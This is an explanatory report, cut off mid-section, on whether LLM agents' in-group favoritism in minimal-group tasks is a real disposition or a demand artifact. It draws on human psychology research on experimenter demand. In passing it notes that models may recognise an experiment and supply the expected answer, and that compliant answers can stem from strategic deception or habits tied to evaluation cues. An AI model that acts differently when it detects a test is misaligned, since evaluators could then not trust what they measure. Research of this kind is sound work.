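# Intergroup Bias in Simulated AI Societies: Real Dispositions or Demand Artifacts

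## The experiment and the rival explanations

Intergroup bias is the tendency to treat members of one's own group (the in-group) better than members of another (the out-group). A standard way to study it is the minimal-group experiment, in which a researcher sorts people into arbitrary groups, then asks each person to divide rewards between a member of one group and a member of the other. Most people give somewhat more to their own group. Researchers have recently given the same task to large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots. Many models also favor whichever group the prompt assigns them to, but researchers disagree about why.

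### The experiment of 1971

Henri Tajfel, Michael Billig, R. P. Bundy and Claude Flament published the original experiment in 1971. Psychologists were already considering whether a label alone might be enough to produce bias. Brown (2011), in *Prejudice*, describes a 1969 Dutch study in which the psychologists Rabbie and Horwitz split schoolchildren into a "green" and a "blue" group and had them rate each other. When a coin toss decided which group got transistor radios and which got nothing, the children rated their own group more favorably. Color alone seemed to have no effect at first, but Rabbie and Horwitz later enlarged that part of the study and found some bias there too.

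Tajfel and his colleagues created groups with almost none of the features that groups normally have. Their first subjects were 64 Bristol schoolboys aged fourteen and fifteen, according to Age of the Sage's *Intergroup Discrimination Experiments*. The boys estimated how many dots had flashed on a screen. The researchers then told them they were "overestimators" or "underestimators", but had assigned these labels at random. In a second experiment, which had 48 boys according to Neeson's *Two Key Studies of Social Identity Theory*, each boy said which of two abstract paintings he preferred and was told that he belonged to the Klee group or the Kandinsky group, named after the painters. Each boy learned his own group in private and did not know who else was in it.

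Then each boy worked through a booklet. Each page identified two other boys by code number and group, and showed a matrix with a row of money amounts for each of them. The boy had to pick one column, which set what both recipients got. He could never award money to himself, which removed self-interest as a motive. In one matrix, the first column gave 18 points to the Klee member and 5 to the Kandinsky member, and each column after it moved one point from the Klee member to the Kandinsky member, ending at 5 and 18. Every column added up to 23, so the choice affected only how the total was divided.

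A large majority of the boys favored their own group on this matrix, but only slightly. The average choice in the Klee group lay between 14 against 9 and 13 against 10, a lead of three to five points out of a possible thirteen. Brown describes the usual pattern as some effort to be fair, combined with a reliable tendency to favor the in-group.

Another matrix made the tilt expensive:

| Column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
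|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klee member | 25 | 23 | 21 | 19 | 17 | 15 | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Kandinsky member | 19 | 18 | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

A Kandinsky boy who only wanted the most money for a fellow member would choose column 1. The group's average choice fell between columns 7 and 8, which gave the Kandinsky recipient six or seven fewer points than column 1 and left him level with the Klee recipient or just ahead. These boys seem to have valued coming out ahead of the other group, apart from the money.

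Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, stressed how little it took to produce this result. The boys had only a trivial connection to their groups, membership was anonymous, and the groups had no conflict of interest or earlier hostility. Psychologists repeated the result more than twenty times in several countries, but went on to argue about what it meant.

### The same task for a language model

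Most of the models in these studies are instruction-tuned. After learning to predict text, they were trained further on example answers and ratings so that they follow requests instead of just continuing the text. On its own, a model answers one prompt and retains nothing afterward. A researcher or engineer turns a model into an LLM agent by giving it a role, some memory and a set of actions, and a program then calls the model repeatedly to choose an action. A simulated society is a group of several such agents that interact or are told they interact.

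The role often includes a persona, a character description for the model to act out. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave each of 64 agents the profile of a boarding-school pupil, with a name, an age, interests and personality traits. A persona can affect results more than the choice of model does. *EigenBench* (2025), a method for comparing the values models display, tested 25 combinations of five models and five persona prompts. The persona accounted for 79 percent of the variance in scores and the model 21 percent.

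A minimal-group prompt can be very short. One might read:

> You are agent A3, a member of the Blue team. Divide 10 points between A5 (Blue team) and A8 (Gold team). The points go to them, and you keep none. Reply with two numbers.

Suppose the agent gives 8 points to the in-group member and 2 to the out-group member. Favoritism is the difference, 6 points. The team names may not have caused it, because a model might give more to whichever recipient the prompt lists first. So the researcher sends the same prompt again without the team names, but still scores the answer by the original team assignments. If the agent now gives 6 and 4, favoritism is 2. The label effect is the drop in favoritism from 6 to 2, or 4 points. Chen (2026) calls this measure the "cue effect" in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* and averages it over many societies of agents.

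Replacing the booklet with a prompt changes the experiment. The Bristol boys handed out real money to boys from their own school, while a model's points are worth nothing. Models are far better subjects for finding out which words affect the result, because a researcher can run a model thousands of times with a single phrase altered, whereas each boy took part once. But *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) points out that models' training text includes detailed descriptions of the classic experiments and their expected results. This makes models worse subjects in another respect, since none of the Bristol boys had read about the minimal-group experiment.

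### Three explanations

One explanation is that the 8 and 2 reflect a real disposition. Human writing is full of people favoring their own group, a model trained on that writing picks up the habit, and a group name triggers it. Wang and colleagues argue for this explanation. They call the bias an intrinsic tendency that reflects patterns absorbed from human social data, and they expect it to be hard to remove for that reason. If they are right, favoritism should also appear in tasks that look nothing like a psychology experiment, and some of it should remain when the agent could have kept the points it gives away.

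A skeptic would attribute the bias to the prompt. The agent knows nothing about the two recipients except their teams, and the prompt tells it that it has no stake in the outcome. In Chen's costless version of the task, the wording is "Points go to them; you receive nothing either way." The team names are the only information that could bear on the answer, and instruction tuning trains models to infer what the requester wants. Psychologists call this kind of cue a demand characteristic, meaning something in a study that reveals to the subject what the researcher is testing or what behavior the researcher expects. On this account, the agent shows bias because it has correctly inferred that the task calls for it.

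Bose divides the suspicion further, using Solomon Asch's conformity experiment as an example. People hear several confederates of the researcher give an obviously wrong answer, and about a third then go along. A model that also goes along may really be susceptible to social pressure, may have recognized the experiment and given the answer expected of a subject, or may be reproducing response statistics from its training text. The same three explanations apply to minimal groups.

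Chen's own explanation is that agents copy their group. In a simulated society that plays several rounds, each agent has a log of who gave what to whom, with team names attached, and it treats others the way it has seen its group treat them. To isolate the log's effect, Chen compares agents that have a log with agents that don't, showing both the team names. If an agent's favoritism is 6 without a log and 8 with one, the history effect is 2. If agents copy, an agent that has watched its own group favor the other group should also favor the other group, which a bias toward one's own side would not predict.

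Copying cannot explain favoritism in a single decision by an agent with no past, because the agent has nothing to copy yet. It is therefore an alternative to the other two explanations only when agents have watched each other act, and it is quite possible that different explanations hold for different parts of the effect.

### What counts as a disposition

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) defines behavioral dispositions as the underlying tendencies that shape how people respond in social contexts. This definition is reasonable but too loose to settle this dispute. In this report, a disposition is a tendency that holds across wordings, tasks and setups that share the same trigger, and that does not depend on a guess about what the researchers want.

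Critics of these experiments would be overreaching if they called favoritism an artifact just because it vanishes when the researcher deletes the team names. A real group bias would also produce no favoritism without the names, because it needs groups to trigger it. A glass in the cupboard is fragile, although the fragility shows only when something hits it. Similarly, the Bristol boys could not have favored the Klee group without knowing who was in it.

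A demand artifact is a result produced by demand characteristics rather than by the tendency the study claims to measure. For example, two models might both answer 8 and 2 to the prompt above. The researcher then rewrites the task as office routine, in which an agent on the Blue team schedules ten hours of computing time for two colleagues, one from Blue and one from Gold. The team names are as visible as before, but nothing suggests an experiment. One model still gives 8 and 2, while the other gives 5 and 5. This suggests that the second model's original answer was a response to the appearance of a study. It doesn't prove it, because an office setting may introduce a norm of fairness that abstract points do not, so a careful researcher would try several such rewrites.

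Whether a result is an artifact also depends on the claim being tested. The second model may have a stable tendency to supply whatever the user seems to want, and an agent that copies others has a stable tendency to conform. Both tendencies are dispositions, but neither is a bias toward one's own group.

A single answer is not enough to decide between these possibilities. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) notes that the same compliant response can come from a stable value, a habit tied to the cues of an evaluation, or strategic deception. The same applies to bad behavior. Asking the model about itself is not much help either. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports that instruction tuning and persona prompts make what models say about their own traits more stable but do not reliably make their behavior consistent.

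The remaining option is to change the setup and watch what the agent does. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) borrows parallel-forms reliability from psychological testing, the requirement that prompts with the same meaning should produce the same score. Models often fail this test, and extra spaces, changed punctuation or reordered examples can shift accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. Bose adds that a claim about a standing disposition is testable only when the prompt does not name the experiment.

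### Other ways to get a misleading result

Besides demand, the rules the researcher writes to link one round to the next can also distort the results, by turning a small difference between agents into a large one between groups. Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, worked this out for simple learning agents that each hold opinions and keep updating how far they trust every other agent. When one agent states an opinion, the listener registers its agreement as a number, *h*. Trust in the speaker rises if *h* is positive and falls if it is negative. A biased listener adds an amount *b* to *h* when the speaker shares its label and subtracts *b* when the speaker has the other label.

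With a mild disagreement of *h* = −0.2 and a bias of *b* = 0.5, a speaker with the same label registers as +0.3 and gains trust, while a speaker with the other label who said exactly the same thing registers as −0.7 and loses it. The next exchange starts from unequal trust, and because these agents move away from the opinions of speakers they distrust, the gap can widen further. Populations of 100 agents ended up in one of four collective states, depending on the size of *b* and on how many agents had the bias. In some of these states, the camps matched the labels. In another, the population split into two camps unrelated to the labels, which can happen even without group bias. A researcher who saw only the final camps could not tell how biased any one agent was. Checking for demand characteristics would not reveal this problem, because the agents in this model don't guess what an experimenter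 wants.

The choice of measure can mislead even in a single decision. On the 1971 matrix where every pair adds up to 23, boys who want more for their own side pick the same column as boys who want less for the other side, and the second matrix is needed to tell them apart. If an agent keeps nine of ten points for itself and gives the last one to its own group, favoritism is only 1, even though the in-group got 100 percent of the points given away. Missing answers can also distort comparisons. Bose ran the painters version on one model, which refused 23.8 percent of the allocations when it had no persona and 1.9 percent when the prompt called it skeptical and independent-minded, so averages over the remaining answers compare two differently filtered samples.

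### What depends on the answer

Researchers now use populations of LLM agents to simulate markets, elections, online communities and organizations. If the agents take sides because they infer from the prompt that they should, a simulated electorate that splits into camps may only reflect the researcher's expectation. If they copy behavior from earlier rounds, the outcome depends on the opening rounds, which the researcher may have set up without much thought. The agents would be plausible stand-ins for people in this respect only if they had learned a group bias, and even then the size of the bias could be wrong.

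We can't assume that AI agents will behave like people. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) describes a rerun, with AI agents, of a study on whether deaths in a crisis make people more inclined to see hostile intent. The agents reacted very differently from the human groups. They focused on uncertainty, and a cue in the wording influenced them more than the deaths did.

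The other use concerns agents that do real work together. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studies systems that mix models from different developers, where the prompt often shows each agent's model family. Those names can act as group labels even though no experimenter added them. Wang and colleagues worry about a more serious boundary between AI agents and humans.

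How engineers should respond to bias between groups of agents depends on its cause. If group names trigger it, engineers have a reason to remove the names from the prompt. If agents copy it from one another, engineers have a reason to watch the first exchanges, since a bad start could spread. If the laboratory result was a demand artifact, we may learn very little from it about agents at work, where nobody is running a study. Caticha and colleagues warn that, whatever the cause, testing agents one at a time will not be enough, because it may detect a bias but cannot show how a whole population with that bias will behave.

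## What psychologists learned from subjects who guess the hypothesis

By 1971, psychologists had known for more than sixty years that a subject may respond to the researcher instead of the task. They had developed several ways to detect this, and some psychologists soon applied those methods to the minimal-group experiment.

### How researchers found the problem

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a retired schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten showed the public a horse, Clever Hans, that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. A commission watched Hans perform in 1904 and found no trick. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the questioner knew the answer and whether the horse could see the questioner. Hans was nearly always right when the questioner knew the answer and stood in view, and nearly always wrong otherwise. Pfungst eventually noticed that people bent forward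 slightly to watch the hoof. When the taps reached the right number, they straightened up a little without realizing it, and Hans stopped tapping in response.

Nobody had cheated, and von Osten believed that Hans could do arithmetic. Hans was instead responding to movements that his questioners didn't notice they were making, which was a remarkable ability. The commission could not have found this out by giving Hans more sums, because every questioner who knew the answer would have supplied the same cue.

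In 1963, Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode showed that a researcher's expectations can affect even animals, which cannot know the hypothesis. They gave twelve psychology students five ordinary laboratory rats each, assigned at random. They told half the students that their rats were bred to run mazes well, and the other half that theirs were bred to run them badly. Over five days of training, the rats described as good maze runners learned the maze better. Their students also reported liking them more and handling them more gently, which may be how the students' expectations affected the rats. Psychologists call the influence of a researcher's own expectations or conduct on a result an experimenter effect.

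Human subjects can also form a theory about what the study is for. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, describes how this came up in research on hypnosis. To test whether hypnotized people obey more readily than people who are awake, he needed a task so tedious or pointless that an ordinary subject would soon refuse to continue.

Orne had great trouble finding such a task. In one attempt, subjects had to add up neighboring numbers on sheets of random digits. Each sheet took 224 additions, and each subject got a stack of about 2,000 sheets. The experimenter took away the subject's watch, promised to return eventually, and left. After five and a half hours, the experimenter gave up. Orne then had subjects pick up a card after finishing each sheet. Every card told them to tear the sheet into at least 32 pieces and start the next one. They still kept going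 for several hours. When asked about it later, subjects explained that it must be an endurance test or something similar. These were informal trials with three or four people per group, so they don't establish how common such persistence is, but they show that some people will spend hours on a pointless task once they have agreed to be in an experiment.

Orne's explanation was that subjects want the study to succeed. Many of them asked at the end whether they had ruined it. They work out what the researcher hopes to show and behave in a way that supports it. The cues they use are the demand characteristics, which can come from campus gossip, the recruitment notice, the researcher's manner or the procedure itself. If a researcher gives the same test twice with some treatment in between, any student will realize that the researcher expects a change. The 1971 booklet is open to the same objection,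 because the groups were the obvious guess for a boy who wondered what the exercise was about.

Orne did not think subjects were consciously obeying. In one of his hypnosis studies, the effect appeared only in subjects who could state the hypothesis, yet long interviews convinced him that they were not deliberately playing along. He also suspected that cues work best when they convey the purpose without being obvious, because subjects who become fully aware of what the researcher wants may bias their responses the other way in an effort to be honest. Rosenthal had seen something similar in experimenters. They biased their results most when their pride was involved, but when he tried to increase the bias by paying them for "good results", it dropped sharply.

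### Checks on what subjects had guessed

Orne believed that every experiment has demand characteristics, so he looked for ways to measure their influence instead of trying to remove them.

The simplest way to detect demand effects is to ask subjects afterward what they thought the study was about. A researcher who asks "You didn't realize that the other fellows were confederates, did you?" invites a no, and subjects have a reason to give one, because admitting to a correct guess could get their data thrown out. Orne called this a "pact of ignorance". In his version, the interviewer starts with an open question about the study's purpose, does not accept "I don't know", and gets to specifics only much later. Ideally, the interviewer has not seen how the subject behaved. The researcher then checks whether behavior follows the subjects' guesses more closely than it follows the experimental treatment.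 If it does, cues about the hypothesis are probably responsible. However, subjects may have inferred the hypothesis from their own behavior, in which case the behavior caused the guess.

To close this loophole, Orne and another psychologist, Henry Riecken, independently proposed questioning people who had never done the experiment. The researcher explains the procedure and shows them the materials, but doesn't have them do the tasks. They then guess the hypothesis and fill in the final tests as if they had taken part. These people must come from the same population as the real subjects, and they can't serve as real subjects later. If their answers resemble the real data, the cues alone could have produced the data.

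As a third check, Orne told people who could not be hypnotized to pretend that they were, and mixed them in with people who were really hypnotized. The experimenter running the session did not know who was pretending, and so was more likely to treat everyone alike. The fakers could deceive trained hypnotists. When fakers can do everything that hypnotized people do, the behavior is no longer evidence of a special hypnotic state, since the cues in the room would have been enough to produce it.

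Orne described these techniques as approximations. They can show that the cues were sufficient to produce a result, but not that real subjects relied on them. This is a particular problem with familiar behavior. Most people could probably predict from everyday experience that others will favor their own side, so a correct prediction would be weak evidence that the booklet gave the answer away, though a wrong one would be more informative.

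A researcher can also keep the cues and remove the supposed cause. When psychologists were reporting that people cut off from sight and sound developed strange mental symptoms, Orne and his colleague Karl Scheibe had subjects spend four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich. One group had signed intimidating release forms and could press a red panic button. The ten control subjects had no button and had been told they were controls for a sensory deprivation study. Neither group experienced sensory deprivation, yet they differed in the direction Orne had predicted on 13 of 14 measures, six of them significantly at a lenient threshold of 10 percent. At least part of what researchers had blamed on isolation could therefore have come from cues such as the release forms and the panic button.

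### Two findings that fell apart

In 1996, John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows reported that students walked more slowly down a corridor after unscrambling sentences that contained words associated with old age. Many psychologists took this as evidence that a few words can change people's behavior without their noticing. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the study in 2012 with 120 subjects, timing the walk with infrared sensors instead of a person with a stopwatch, and found that the words had no effect on walking speed.

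Doyen and colleagues then ran a second experiment with 50 subjects and ten experimenters. They led half the experimenters to expect that subjects who had seen the old-age words would walk slowly, and the other half to expect that they would walk fast. This time the sensors did register a slowdown, but only with experimenters who expected one. Because the timing was automatic, biased use of a stopwatch can't explain the result. The experimenters had somehow passed their expectation on to the subjects, much as von Osten had passed the answers to his horse.

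The Stanford Prison Experiment, also from 1971, had a different flaw. Philip Zimbardo paid two dozen young men to act as guards and prisoners in a university basement and stopped after six of the planned fourteen days because the guards had become abusive. He presented the abuse as behavior ordinary people slip into once they have the role. Ali Banuazizi and Siamak Movahedi challenged him in 1975 with a version of the check Orne and Riecken had proposed. They described the setup to students who had not heard of the study. About four in five guessed the hypothesis, and most predicted that the guards would be hostile.

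Thayer and Saarni (1975), in *Demand characteristics are everywhere (anyway)*, objected that this ignores the demand characteristics of real life. They have a point, since a guard in a real prison also works out what his superiors expect. But this supports Zimbardo's conclusion only if the pressure on the guards came from their role and not from the researchers. In 2019, Thibault Le Texier published evidence from the experiment's archives that much of it came from the researchers. They had briefed the guards beforehand, supplied rules and a daily schedule, and described the atmosphere they wanted. On one recording, a member of the research team playing the warden urges a reluctant guard to be tougher. The guards had reason to think they were helping to run the experiment rather than being studied in it.

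A faithful repetition would not have exposed either problem, because it keeps the cue that may have produced the result. If every laboratory that repeats the walking study uses an experimenter who knows what should happen, every success has the same flaw. The twenty or more successful repetitions of the minimal-group experiment are good evidence that the booklet produces favoritism, but they don't show whether it does so by hinting at the answer.

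### Putting bounds on demand

de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, offer a way to estimate how much of a result demand could explain. Their idea is to add demand deliberately, in both directions, and see how far people's behavior moves.

Random assignment doesn't stop subjects' guesses about the hypothesis from biasing the result, because subjects can infer what the researcher wants from the treatment itself. Suppose people decide how much of $10 to give to a stranger, who knows about the decision in one version of the experiment but not in the other. Without trying to please the researcher, they would give $4 in both. But in the first version they infer that the researcher wants generosity and give $5, and in the second they infer that the researcher wants selfishness and give nothing. The researcher measures a $5 effect when the true effect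 is zero. Demand effects cancel out only if they change behavior by the same amount in both versions.

Call the action people would take without any wish to please the researcher *a*. Researchers never see *a* directly. They see *a*ᴸ, which includes whatever hidden demand the study contains. So they run two extra groups. One hears that the researchers expect more of the behavior than usual, which yields *a*⁺, and the other hears that they expect less, which yields *a*⁻. The method then makes two assumptions:

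- Monotone response: *a*⁻ ≤ *a*ᴸ ≤ *a*⁺. Pushing people toward an action never makes them do less of it, and pushing them away never makes them do more.
- Bounding: *a*⁻ ≤ *a* ≤ *a*⁺. The deliberate push is strong enough to outweigh any hidden demand working against it.

If both hold in the treatment condition (1) and the control condition (0), the true treatment effect must lie within these limits:

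*a*⁻(1) − *a*⁺(0) ≤ *a*(1) − *a*(0) ≤ *a*⁺(1) − *a*⁻(0)

The lower limit compares treated subjects whom the researcher pushed to respond lower with control subjects pushed to respond higher, which is the comparison least favorable to the hypothesis. If the lower limit is still above zero, demand alone can't explain a positive effect.

de Quidt and colleagues tried this on a study of pay and effort, in which people pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes. Some earned a cent per 100 points and others earned nothing for their score. With a mild push ("We expect that..."), the effect of pay lay between 0.67 and 0.75 standard deviations, a standard deviation being a measure of how much individuals typically differ. With a strong push ("You will do us a favor if..."), the limits widened to 0.23 and 1.21. Even the people who were paid and then asked to slack off worked harder than the people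 who were unpaid and asked to work hard.

Across eleven tasks and about 19,000 online participants, the gap between the two mild pushes averaged only 0.13 standard deviations, and in most tasks it was too small to distinguish from zero. The gap between the strong pushes averaged 0.6. Participants also reacted more to the pushes when deciding how much to give or return to another person than in most other tasks. This is a reason for some caution about minimal-group experiments, where the whole task is giving things to people.

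Researchers can check the first assumption by giving the same person the task twice, before and after an explicit request. About 65 percent of people moved in the requested direction, 30 percent did not move, and only 5 percent did the opposite, so Orne's subjects who lean over backward seem to be rare. The second assumption is harder to check because nobody observes *a*. In the model that de Quidt and colleagues use, the assumption holds when people want to please the researcher and learn at least as much about the researcher's wishes from the explicit message as from the hidden cues. That seems likely when the procedure is bland, but less certain when it makes the study's purpose almost obvious.

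In minimal-group experiments, bounding the effect of group names requires a control condition without names, but a message about favoring one's group would reintroduce the groups to that condition. It is simpler to show the names and bound favoritism itself. If people still give more to their own group just after reading that the researchers expect them to treat both groups equally, and the two assumptions hold, then demand can't be the whole explanation.

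### How large the effects are

Recent studies suggest that most people don't change their behavior much when they learn the hypothesis. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that the potential impact of demand effects is limited, that good design is normally enough to deal with them, and that bounding works well where doubts remain.

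*The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* (Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the harshest tests of whether a dishonest researcher could erase a known effect. The researchers used the strong "do us a favor" message in both conditions of an experiment, asking for higher responses in one and lower responses in the other. For example, people tend to overvalue long shots and undervalue near certainties. The 236 students in the laboratory sample valued a one-in-ten chance of winning $10 at $1.87 on average (expected value $1) and a nine-in-ten chance at $6.33 (expected value $9). When the researchers asked for lower values on the long shot and higher values on the near certainty, the averages were $1.74 and $6.11, and the pattern remained.

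The one exception was that, in the larger online samples, strong opposing messages could produce a false effect when the true difference was close to zero. This matters because a skeptic about minimal groups believes the true difference is zero. Still, the messages in the experiment were blatant requests, and a booklet with group names in it is much subtler.

In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) set out to validate a method for reducing demand effects but found no such effects. They recruited 2,252 people through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and told some of them what the researchers expected. Afterward they asked everyone to guess the hypothesis, so they could tell whether people had missed the cue or had understood it and ignored it.

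| Experiment | Measure | Told to expect more | No cue | Told to expect less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing $1 with a stranger | Thought the hypothesis was a large gift | 57% | 14% | 7% |
| | Average gift | $0.35 | $0.32 | $0.31 |
| Vet who experiments on animals | Thought the hypothesis was that people would quit | 85% | 61% | 32% |
| | Chose to quit | 58% | 55% | 53% |

Beliefs about the hypothesis moved a great deal and behavior hardly at all. None of the differences in behavior was statistically significant.

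The third experiment bears more directly on group bias. Liberals and conservatives rated, from 0 to 100, how warmly they felt toward the average member of their own political camp. Depending on their group, they then read that a series of images would raise their warmth, lower it or leave it unchanged, and watched the images flash by far too quickly to have much effect. The average rating changed by less than a quarter of a point in every group. Pooling the three experiments, Woodley and colleagues conclude that demand effects in such studies are unlikely to exceed 0.2 standard deviations.

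There are good reasons not to extend this to every experiment. Coles, Wyatt and Frank (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, combined 252 results from 52 studies and found an average shift of 0.21 standard deviations toward the hypothesis. By their estimates, a new study could plausibly find anything from a shift of 0.89 standard deviations toward the hypothesis to one of 0.46 against it. Woodley and colleagues point out that most of these studies tested students in person, and that effects were smaller online.

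Woodley and colleagues also note that their participants may have had settled views about generosity, animals and politics, and that people may be easier to influence on tasks where they have no opinion. A minimal-group experiment is such a task, because nobody arrives with a view on how many points the Kandinsky group deserves. And if Orne was right that cues work best when they are not obvious, experiments that state the hypothesis could miss the effects he had in mind. The recent evidence makes demand a less likely explanation for a large and reliable result, but researchers need to test minimal groups separately.

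### The dispute over minimal groups

Harold Gerard and Michael Hoyt raised the demand objection in 1974, three years after the Bristol study appeared. In 1982, Lindsay St. Claire and John Turner tested it with a method close to the one that Orne and Riecken had proposed. They gave observers the same cues as the real subjects but didn't put them into groups, and asked them to predict how people in the groups would divide the rewards. The observers predicted more fairness than the real subjects showed. If the cues had suggested that people should favor their own group, the observers should have picked that up, but they seem to have read the cues as a call for fairness. This is evidence against the objection, but it isn't conclusive, since being in a group may make a person notice cues that an onlooker misses. In 1994, Norman Berkowitz argued that subjects' expectancies still confounded the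 bias in Tajfel's procedure.

Tajfel's own first explanation sounds a lot like demand. Durrheim, Quayle and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the Evolution of Ingroup Favoritism Using a Minimal Group Interaction Paradigm*, recall that he first attributed the boys' behavior to the social expectations they brought with them. He thought they wanted to act appropriately in a strange situation and had learned that one should be loyal to one's group and also fair. Only later did he conclude that people favor their group to feel better about themselves.

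Unlike a demand characteristic, a norm of this kind also applies outside the laboratory. Boys who have learned to stick with their team will do so on the playground too, whereas a boy who is trying to please the researcher has no reason to do it once the researcher is gone. Pechar and Kranton (2017), in *Moderators of Intergroup Discrimination in the Minimal Group Paradigm*, reviewed minimal-group experiments since 1970 and found the strongest evidence for the influence of norms that researchers had brought to subjects' minds. Durrheim and colleagues add that even calling the rewards "points" rather than "payment" can change which norm people think applies.

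Other critics suspected self-interest. The boys could not award money to themselves, but each would receive money from the others. A boy who expected members of his group to favor one another could favor them too, hoping to profit when they did the same. Jacob Rabbie and colleagues tested this in 1989 by telling people that they would receive money only from their own group, only from the other group, or from both. People gave most to the group they depended on, even when it was the other group. In 1993, David Karp and colleagues paid subjects a fixed sum, so that nobody's earnings depended on anyone else's choices, and favoritism disappeared.

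In 1996, André Gagnon and Richard Bourhis reported results that contradicted what had looked like a strong case for self-interest. Subjects with a guaranteed payment discriminated as much as those who depended on others, and those who discriminated were the ones who identified with their group. In a later experiment by Lowell Gaertner and Chester Insko, women favored their own group whether or not their rewards depended on others, but men did so only when their rewards depended on others.

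Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues studied the question using the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both do well if both cooperate, but each does best by defecting while the other cooperates. When the two chose at the same time, people cooperated more with members of their own group. The favoritism vanished when the first player knew that the second would see the choice before responding. The first player could then win the other's cooperation directly, without having to trust that members of the same group help each other. Brent Simpson objected that the second player has nothing to gain from cooperating, and found that second players still favored their own group.

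Yamagishi and Nobuhiro Mifune replied with a simpler experiment. One person, the giver, divided money with another, who had no say in it. Givers favored their own group when both people knew each other's group, but not when the recipient didn't know the giver's group. Yamagishi and Mifune concluded that people favor their group to protect their reputation within it. The result is also hard to explain as a demand effect, although they weren't testing for one. The giver saw the recipient's group in both versions, so someone who thought the researcher wanted them to use the labels could have used them either way. The instructions about who knew what could themselves have been a cue, but subjects would have needed a fairly sophisticated theory of the study to act on it.

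Durrheim and colleagues doubt that anyone can separate group identity from expected reciprocity. They cite work by Michael Platow and colleagues in which sorting people into groups was enough to make them feel they depended on each other. If a label creates the expectation of reciprocity, a study that varies the label also varies the expectation. In their own experiments, Durrheim and colleagues let people interact over repeated rounds, and favoritism rose or fell depending on how equal the groups were at the start.

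Some laboratories have failed to find the effect. *Addressing Replicability Concerns via Adversarial Collaboration* (Kerr, 2017) describes an experiment that grew out of one such failure. Researchers who had obtained different results designed it together, so that neither side could blame the other's methods. They tested 412 students in the United States and Australia in 1993, though the article appeared only in 2018. They suspected that the results depended on whether people sat alone or with others, whether they heard or read the instructions, and which country they were in. The first two factors can also introduce demand characteristics and experimenter effects, because people in a room can watch each other and hear the tone of voice of whoever reads the instructions aloud. When experienced researchers think that such details could decide the outcome, it is hard to regard the effect as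 an automatic response to a label.

The students in that study used Tajfel's matrices, which Kerr says can separate four motives: giving the in-group member as much as possible, getting as far ahead of the out-group member as possible, being fair, and giving away the largest total. Researchers measure the strength of one motive against another by comparing choices on a matrix where both motives favor the same column with choices on one where they favor opposite ends. A demand account therefore has to explain why people favor their own group, why they stop well short of the most biased option, and why some give up money for their own group to stay ahead.

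Enough of the evidence has held up for many psychologists to treat the effect as real. *Mere Membership* (Dunham, 2018) argues that random assignment to an unfamiliar group produces a wide range of biases, even when people sit alone and know nothing about the groups. Demand probably isn't the main cause, given what St. Claire and Turner's observers predicted and how favoritism changes with who knows whose group. But the bias is modest, competes with fairness, and depends on what people think members of a group owe each other. It may also depend on where people live. *PSA008*, the Psychological Science Accelerator's plan for a large cross-cultural study, starts from the premise that researchers still don't know how much of the bias comes from particular social contexts and how much from general human psychology.

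## The case for a real group bias in the models

If language models have a group bias of their own, they most likely got it from their training text. That text covers many pairs of groups, from football clubs to countries, so a model can learn a general pattern of favoring one's own side as well as opinions about particular groups. It could then apply the pattern to a group with an invented name.

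Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, argues that the models have a real group bias. Lee describes the training text as full of stories about loyalty, outside threats and coalitions. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan showed in 2017 that word embeddings, an older way of representing words as lists of numbers, absorb many of the associations that psychologists measure in people. But Lee acknowledges that an association doesn't necessarily affect behavior. A model could associate "us" with good things and still treat everyone alike, especially if its developers had trained it to be fair. Defenders of the view therefore have to show both that the bias in the text gets into the model and that it changes how an agent acts.

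### Sentences that begin with "we" and "they"

*Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that models absorb the bias. The researchers had each of 77 models complete sentences beginning "We are" or "They are" until they had at least 1,000 usable sentences of each kind. A separate program classified every sentence as positive, neutral or negative. One version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continued "We are" with "a group of talented young people". Another model continued "They are" with a crude insult.

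Of the 56 models that Hu and colleagues tested with the bare prompt, 52 were more positive about "we" and 50 were more negative about "they". The table gives the difference in odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For example, if 30 percent of a model's "they" sentences were positive and the odds were 93 percent higher for "we", about 45 percent of its "we" sentences would be positive.

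| Source of the sentences | Odds of a positive sentence, "we" compared with "they" | Odds of a negative sentence, "they" compared with "we" |
|---|---|---|
| Human text from the web | 68% higher | 70% higher |
| Models given the bare prompt | 93% higher | 115% higher |
| Models in real conversations | 80% higher | 57% higher |
| Users in the same conversations | 86% higher | 158% higher |
| Three model families before training on partisan posts | 86% higher | 83% higher |
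| The same families afterward | 361% higher | 550% higher |

The human text came from four large collections that developers commonly use for training. Most of the models tested with the bare prompt were about as biased as this text, with 44 statistically indistinguishable from the human average in warmth toward "we" and 42 in negativity toward "they".

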